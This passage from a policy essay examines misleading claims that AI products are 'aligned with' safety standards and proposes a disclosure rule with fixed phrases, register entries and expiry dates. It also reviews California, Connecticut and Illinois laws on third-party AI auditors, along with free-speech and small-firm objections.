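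| "Aligned with" ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI framework | An audit, or any threshold | Nobody | For ISO certificates only, and incomplete | Corporate customers | No known penalty |
| Private AI seals | Separation between adviser, tester and issuer | The issuer | Some issuers publish lists | Companies, news readers and parents | No known penalty for the newer AI seals |
| "Signatory" of a safety pledge | Common limits and proof of compliance | The governments and companies that wrote the text | Lists of signatures, not of compliance | The public, customers and regulators | Mostly embarrassment; possible fines in the EU and California |

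In all seven cases, readers could not easily check what was missing, and the claim appeared alongside a name they already trusted. In most cases that name came from outside, but Microsoft used its own. The cases differ most in whether anyone had both the means and a reason to reject the weaker claim.

Controlling the wording was not enough. Microsoft and NIST both decided what their labels meant, but only Microsoft earned money from a looser meaning.

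A register helped when it covered what was being sold, as NIST's does and a list of signatories does not, but only if buyers checked it. The lack of a register mattered most for SOC 2, where only a leak revealed the repeated test results.

The buyers' own rules probably mattered more than either. A vendor cannot sell US agencies encryption that is merely "compliant", and Home Depot's promise to prefer certified wood gave timber companies a similar reason to accept audits. Neither buyer had to educate the whole market. As in the hospital example, a certificate can pay for itself when a modest share of buyers insists on it, provided they spend enough.

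Penalties are harder to assess. The FTC brought few cases against fake seals, the Vista buyers got nothing as a group, and most of the larger settlements with government contractors depended on insiders. The experiment by Dulleck and colleagues suggests that a duty sellers cannot escape works well, but few of the penalties in the table are nearly that hard to escape.

These comparisons cannot isolate one cause. FIPS 140 has defined terms, a register and customers who must use validated products, so its record does not show which matters most. The timber case is more informative, since the industry's scheme became stricter without a new law requiring it. But the campaigners' public comparisons and the retailers' demands came at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

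### Do expert buyers believe the label?

Professional buyers may know that "aligned with" means little and accept it only because a procurement form has a box for it. If so, they aren't confused about the label but are meeting a requirement, like a traveller who buys the cheapest insurance a visa office will accept.

The SOC 2 case supports this best. DeepDelver describes large customers that never opened the report, and customers who believed in it would probably have wanted to know what was in it.

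Other evidence suggests that some buyers do check these claims. Some customers pressed Delve's clients for details, and DeepDelver's company lost deals because of it. If every buyer in the hospital example accepted either claim, no vendor would pay for a certificate to win customers, yet several large technology companies have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. They may have had other reasons, such as preparing for regulation, but companies that sell to large businesses presumably think some customers notice the difference.

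The explanation also fails for shoppers, who have no form to fill in. The students rated products as greener when they carried the unsupported word "ecological", and had nothing to gain by pretending.

None of the studies described here asked professional buyers to choose between "certified" and "aligned" offers at different prices. If buyers in such a study chose the "aligned" vendor despite rating it much less likely to pass, the form would be the better explanation, whereas confusion would be the better explanation if they rated the two vendors equally likely to pass.

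A certified vendor cannot charge more for its audit whether a hospital misunderstands "aligned with" or knowingly accepts it, but the risk falls on different people. A hospital that misunderstands the label is itself a victim of it. One that knowingly ticks the box passes the risk on to patients, who never saw the form and cannot choose another supplier. Explaining the term to the procurement officer would help only the first hospital. The second would have to change its form so that "aligned with" alone was no longer enough to tick the box.

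## Disclosure rules for claims about AI safety standards

A hospital can rewrite its own procurement form, but it can't control what vendors tell everyone else. Lawmakers could regulate those claims. Under one possible rule, a company that names an AI safety standard to promote itself or its product would have to fill in seven fields.

| Field | What the company would state | Case that shows the need for it |
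|---|---|---|
| Standard and version | The exact title, number and year | AI Clearing's certificate referred to a final draft, and AAM cites "ISO" without a number |
| Relation word | A phrase from a closed list | "FIPS compliant" sounds like "FIPS validated" |
| Assessor and payer | Who checked, who paid, and what else the assessor does for the company | AIUC helps its clients prepare and then tests them |
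| Scope | The product, model version and use | CMiC's certificate covers a chatbot but not the agents sold with it |
| Date and expiry | When the check ended and when the claim lapses | Websites kept displaying TRUSTe seals after TRUSTe had skipped its reviews |
| Requirements not met | Each one, by number | "Vista Capable" computers lacked the features Microsoft promoted most |
| Register entry | A number that leads to the full statement | Nobody could compare Delve's reports until they leaked |

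The most important part of a claim about an AI safety standard is the phrase that relates the product to the standard, such as "aligned with" or "compatible with." NIST set a few phrases for claims about FIPS 140, but a list for AI would have to be longer because some AI documents have no official certificate and others are pledges.

| Phrase | Fixed meaning |
|---|---|
| "Certified to" | An accredited certifier has issued a certificate, which is still valid |
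| "Independently assessed against" | An outside body that did not help with the work has checked every requirement, and the register shows the result |
| "Self-assessed as meeting" | The company has checked every requirement and believes that it meets them all |
| "Partly meets" | The company meets some requirements and lists the others |
| "Informed by" | The company used the document but does not claim to meet it |
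| "Signed" | The company has signed the parts it names, whether or not it has kept its promises |

The list of six phrases does not include "aligned with", "consistent with" or "ready for". A company that uses one of these terms honestly knows which of the six listed phrases is close to what it means.

Disclosing who paid an assessor is not enough to show whether the assessor is independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of AI evaluators. In one invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has invested in the company, and during the evaluation the sister offers her brother a job. Bak-Coleman argues that the guidelines are weak on family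 ties, pending job offers and donors' investments. An evaluator who hopes for access to a company's next model also has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Disclosure cannot remove that motive, but the company could at least state how often it has used the same assessor.

The expiry field needs both a date and a list of events that end the claim early. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want a finding to lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. Under such a rule, a company that replaced the model behind its product would have to withdraw its claim or repeat the check.

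The company would file its own register entry, and the register's owner would publish it without approving it. The advertisement would need only the relation word, the number of unmet requirements and the entry number, so it could stay short.

### One press release, before and after

Suppose Brindle's maker announces:

> Brindle, the AI assistant that hospitals trust, is now aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. An independent review confirmed our commitment to safe and responsible AI.

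The company had paid a consultancy, Harrow Lane, to review how it develops and runs Brindle. Harrow Lane had also written the company's risk policy a few months earlier, with NIST's framework open on the desk. The review found that the company did not properly monitor Brindle after release and had never carried out an internal audit, although ISO/IEC 42001 requires both. The announcement leaves all of this out. Under the rule, it would read:

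> The way we develop and run Brindle 4.2 partly meets ISO/IEC 42001:2023. We do not yet meet clause 9.1 (monitoring) or clause 9.2 (internal audit). This statement covers only Brindle as hospitals use it to draft replies that a nurse checks. Harrow Lane, which we paid, reviewed our work on 12 October 2026 and also wrote our risk policy. That policy is informed by NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, but we have not checked ourselves against the framework. This statement lapses on 12 October 2027, or earlier if we change the model. It is register entry 00417.

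Harrow Lane could not write "independently assessed", because it had reviewed its own policy. A hospital would also know to ask how the company would find out that Brindle's drafts had started to leave out drug warnings if nobody monitors Brindle properly.

The new version still doesn't show how often Brindle makes mistakes, so a hospital that wants that figure would have to ask for test results.

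### Disclosure, reserved words or a ban

Lawmakers could instead restrict only the strongest terms, such as "certified", to companies that meet a stated condition, and leave other terms unregulated. They could go further and forbid companies from naming a standard in their marketing unless an outside body has assessed them.

The earlier market of 100 hospital vendors shows how the three rules differ. Twenty vendors are certified, 30 say they are "aligned with" the standard (6 would pass an audit), and 50 make no claim (4 would pass). The top price is $10,000.

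| Rule | Each certified vendor gets | Each of the 6 good "aligned" vendors gets | Each of the other 24 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, and hospitals confuse the claims | $5,200 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Reserved words that hospitals understand | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Ban on naming the standard without an assessment | $10,000 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Disclosure, and everyone is honest | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
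| Disclosure, and 6 of the 24 lie | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 for the liars, $0 for the others |

If a ban stops uncertified vendors from mentioning the standard, hospitals can't tell the 30 "aligned" vendors from the 50 that never claimed anything. Only 10 of these 80 would pass an audit, so hospitals pay each of the 80 $1,250. The ban protects certified vendors even if hospitals don't know what terms like "aligned" mean, because only certified vendors can mention the standard. But it hurts the 6 good vendors that cannot afford an audit, and it slightly helps the 50 that never claimed anything.

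Disclosure gives hospitals the most information, but only if vendors tell the truth. If 6 bad vendors join the good ones in claiming to meet every requirement, only half of the 12 claims are true. An audit is then worth $5,000 a year to a good vendor, which is a reason to keep paying for one. Lies would be easier to prove than they are now, because "We meet clause 9.2" is false if the company has never done an internal audit. The zeros in the table are too low, since a real hospital would probably pay something for a vendor that lacked only an internal audit.

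A ban also causes practical problems. NIST's AI framework has no official assessment, so companies might never be able to mention it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, which is hard to do without naming any.

For sales to businesses, it seems best to require disclosure from every company and to reserve "certified to" and "independently assessed against" for those with the evidence. A ban on unassessed seals makes more sense for consumer products such as talking toys, since few parents will look up a standard's clauses. The EU has already chosen a ban for environmental labels, which are also aimed at consumers.

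### What current law supplies

American law forbids deceptive claims, but regulators and courts must judge the wording case by case. Several states have passed laws on who may check AI systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two of them on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. The deadline applies to the rules, so California may not have any designated verifiers by then. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend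 on the result. AI companies do not have to hire one.

The agency must also publish a notice on its website that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. But SB 813 does not regulate how an assessed company advertises the outcome. A company could put "verified by a California-designated organisation" on its home page without saying what the organisation had verified. The law also does not forbid an undesignated firm from calling itself an independent verification organisation, although general rules on deception would still apply.

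An early version of SB 813 would have made such labels much more valuable. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. That is safer, because a lenient certifier cannot give its clients this presumption.

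AB 1405, the other Californian law, has an advertising rule for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. Auditors must show their registration number in all advertising for these audits. The audited company has no equivalent duty. It receives a report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything the auditor could not examine, but it may keep the report private and advertise only the favourable results.

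The law is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit probably falls outside it. To register, an auditor pays a fee and files information such as its procedures, its accreditations and the standards it applies, but the agency does not have to test the auditor's competence first. "California-registered AI auditor" could therefore become a near-miss label itself. The state's register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but the auditor's advertisements need only include its registration number.

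AB 1405 has fairly strict rules on independence. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so Harrow Lane could not have reviewed its own risk policy in a covered audit. They may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and a firm may not assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a major role in the audited work in the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that ban, so auditors can still make such moves, which is one of Bak-Coleman's worries.

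The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), originally HB 5222, has the state's consumer protection department run a trial with at most five verification organisations from October 2027 until March 2031. Each applicant proposes its own definition and measurements of acceptable risk, so "verified" could mean something different for each verifier. A verifier must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment or intended use. The state can drop a verifier if its process is misleading, or if a model it approved causes the kind of harm the process should have caught.

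OLR (2026), the Connecticut legislature's research office, explains that an earlier bill would have used verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The final version has them check models against best practices for preventing harm instead. A company could hold a genuine verification and still break the state's privacy law. Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification, stresses that participation is voluntary.

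Companies that take part must do so "in a manner that is transparent to the public", but the Connecticut law prescribes no wording. It does prescribe wording for a pricing disclosure. From February 2027, an online seller that uses personal data to raise a customer's price must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" or something very similar.

Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers under a law signed in July. These developers must also publish high-level summaries of the findings, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

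| Field | Nearest duty in these state laws | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and version | Auditors tell California which standards they apply | Any duty on the company making the claim |
| Relation word | None | Fixed meanings |
| Assessor and payer | California's independence rules | A duty to name the assessor in public |
| Scope | Reports under AB 1405 state it | Publication |
| Date and expiry | Reports under AB 1405 carry a date; Connecticut requires reassessment after material changes | A date on which the claim lapses |
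| Requirements not met | Reports under AB 1405 suggest repairs for deficiencies; Illinois requires a public summary | A public list |
| Register entry | California will list auditors | The companies and products they audited |

California could fill several of these gaps with a short amendment to AB 1405. The amendment would require anyone who advertises the result of a covered audit to publish the claim alongside the report's scope and limitations, which the auditor already has to write.

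### Assurance levels and licensed verifiers

"Independently assessed" can describe a week of tests on a public chatbot or months of work inside a developer's offices. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how deeply an auditor has looked. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but an auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company.

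The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Every report would state its scope and level. Readers would learn far more from a claim that includes the level, such as "independently assessed at AAL-1", than from "independently assessed" alone.

But levels make new near-miss labels possible. A company could advertise an "AAL audit" and omit the number, much as a cloud provider can write "FedRAMP Certified" without its class. Auditors might also overstate the level of their own work. Brundage and colleagues want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the regulator that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out or arrange such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they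 have an interest in the market growing, but also in keeping careless competitors out.

Other proposals would make checks compulsory. According to the California committee's analysis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June 2026 that governments should treat frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test models above a certain amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also have evaluators publish reviews of a developer's risk reports, including their view of whether it had redacted too much.

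A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would license verification organisations and have large frontier developers hire one twice a year. Under either scheme, a claim of official approval would have real force but would cover only certain developers and dangers. A vendor whose product ran on an approved model could truthfully mention the approval to a hospital, even if nobody had tested what the product told patients. The scope field would therefore still be necessary.

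The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The digital rights group points to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of hiring software, but whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

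### Burdens on small firms and open-source developers

A rule with seven fields could deter a two-person start-up with no compliance department from mentioning standards at all. But the rule would apply only to companies that chose to name a standard, and those that had done the work would already know the answers. A firm that cannot fill in the fields should not make the claim. The larger burden is probably the fear of a lawsuit over an honest mistake. Regulators could let firms correct an entry before penalising them, just as AB 1405 gives auditors notice and a chance to fix a problem before the state removes them from its register.

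Disclosure rules would also help small firms as buyers. The European think tank interface observes that carmakers can demand certificates from their suppliers, whereas start-ups that build on a large developer's AI model get "take it or leave it" terms. These start-ups can't make the developer explain what "aligned with" covers, so a legal duty to explain would help them more than it would help a large bank with its own lawyers.

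Open-source software needs an exemption for people who aren't selling anything. A volunteer who writes "informed by NIST's framework" in a project's notes should not have to register. If a company releases a model to promote its business, its disclosure statement would cover only the version it published. Anyone who altered the model and wanted to advertise it as following a standard would need a new statement.

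### Free speech

In the United States, companies could challenge the rule as compelled speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and in *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that prevent deception, as long as they are not unduly burdensome. The lawyer in that case had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. "Aligned with" can similarly mislead by omission.

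Dates, versions and assessors' names fit easily into that category. The list of unmet requirements is riskier. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make companies describe their products as not found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that fund war in central Africa. An important difference is that under the model rule, the company itself decides which requirements it has not met and writes the list.

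The closed list of phrases is harder to defend legally because it forbids words that may be true. In *Peel* (1990), a majority of the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not punish a lawyer whose letterhead truthfully described him as a certified trial specialist, though the justices disagreed about the reasons. The leading opinion suggested that a state could require a disclaimer about the certifying organisation. American lawmakers may therefore have to let companies use "aligned with" if one of the six fixed phrases appears beside it. An outright ban on naming a standard would be the hardest rule to defend.

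In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a notice that California required unlicensed pregnancy centres to give, partly because a two-word billboard would have needed 29 more words in as many as 13 languages. That is a good legal reason to keep the disclosure in an advertisement short and put the details in the register.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

Few people noticed Microsoft's explanations of its Vista stickers, and the SOC 2 reports went unopened. Both examples support the worry that people won't read disclosures. Most hospital staff would never look up entry 00417.

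However, the rule can work even if most people never read the entries. In the hospital market, a $1,000 audit pays for itself once more than one buyer in eight can tell the claims apart. A procurement officer could set a form to accept only "certified to" and wouldn't have to think about the wording again. Competitors and journalists would also have a reason to search the register, and software could flag identical text filed by many companies. Writing the entry may also change behaviour, because somebody at the company has to sign a statement such as "we have never done an internal audit".

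This answer works less well for parents and patients, who have no procurement officer.

### Immature standards

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405 partly because they considered the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. These descriptions can both be right, since a market can have many sellers without agreed methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they intend.

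These are strong arguments against compulsory certification but weak ones against disclosure. If a standard is too new for anyone to certify against it, a company can still write "informed by" and name the version of the standard. A company that cites an immature standard in its marketing has more to explain.

The trade group TechNet raised a more serious problem when it opposed an earlier version of SB 813. Ohio, Connecticut and California were each developing their own approach to verification, so companies could face conflicting best practices. Conflicting definitions would make a closed list of words worse than no list, because buyers would see new misleading labels if "partly meets" meant one thing in Ohio and another in California. A single body such as NIST should define the words, and states could then adopt its definitions by reference.

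### Honest companies that fall short

The rule could put candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that met nearly every requirement of a standard would have to publish the ones it failed, while a careless rival could write "safety is our highest priority" and disclose nothing. The first company might then stop mentioning the standard, or even stop working towards it.

Lawmakers can reduce that risk by making it safe for companies to disclose gaps. SB 813 already provides that failing to meet a standard under it does not, by itself, make a company liable, and a disclosure rule could give the same protection for requirements a company lists as unmet. Companies also need a way to withhold details of a gap that would help an attacker. SB 813 lets verifiers redact sensitive details from their annual reports if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. A company could do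 the same with its list, so readers would know it was incomplete.

The careless rival is harder to deal with because it names no standard. The rule could extend to phrases that plainly evoke one, such as "meets international AI safety standards", but it could not cover every claim about safety. Buyers would have to notice when a vendor names no standard and ask for a register entry. A large customer can insist on one, but a small clinic may have to buy from whichever vendor will sell to it, even without an entry.

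Nobody yet knows how many companies would stay silent. Connecticut has to evaluate its trial by the end of 2028, and the evaluators may look at how much industry took part. That could show whether companies accept outside checks when they have a choice, but not what they would do if they had to list their own failures.
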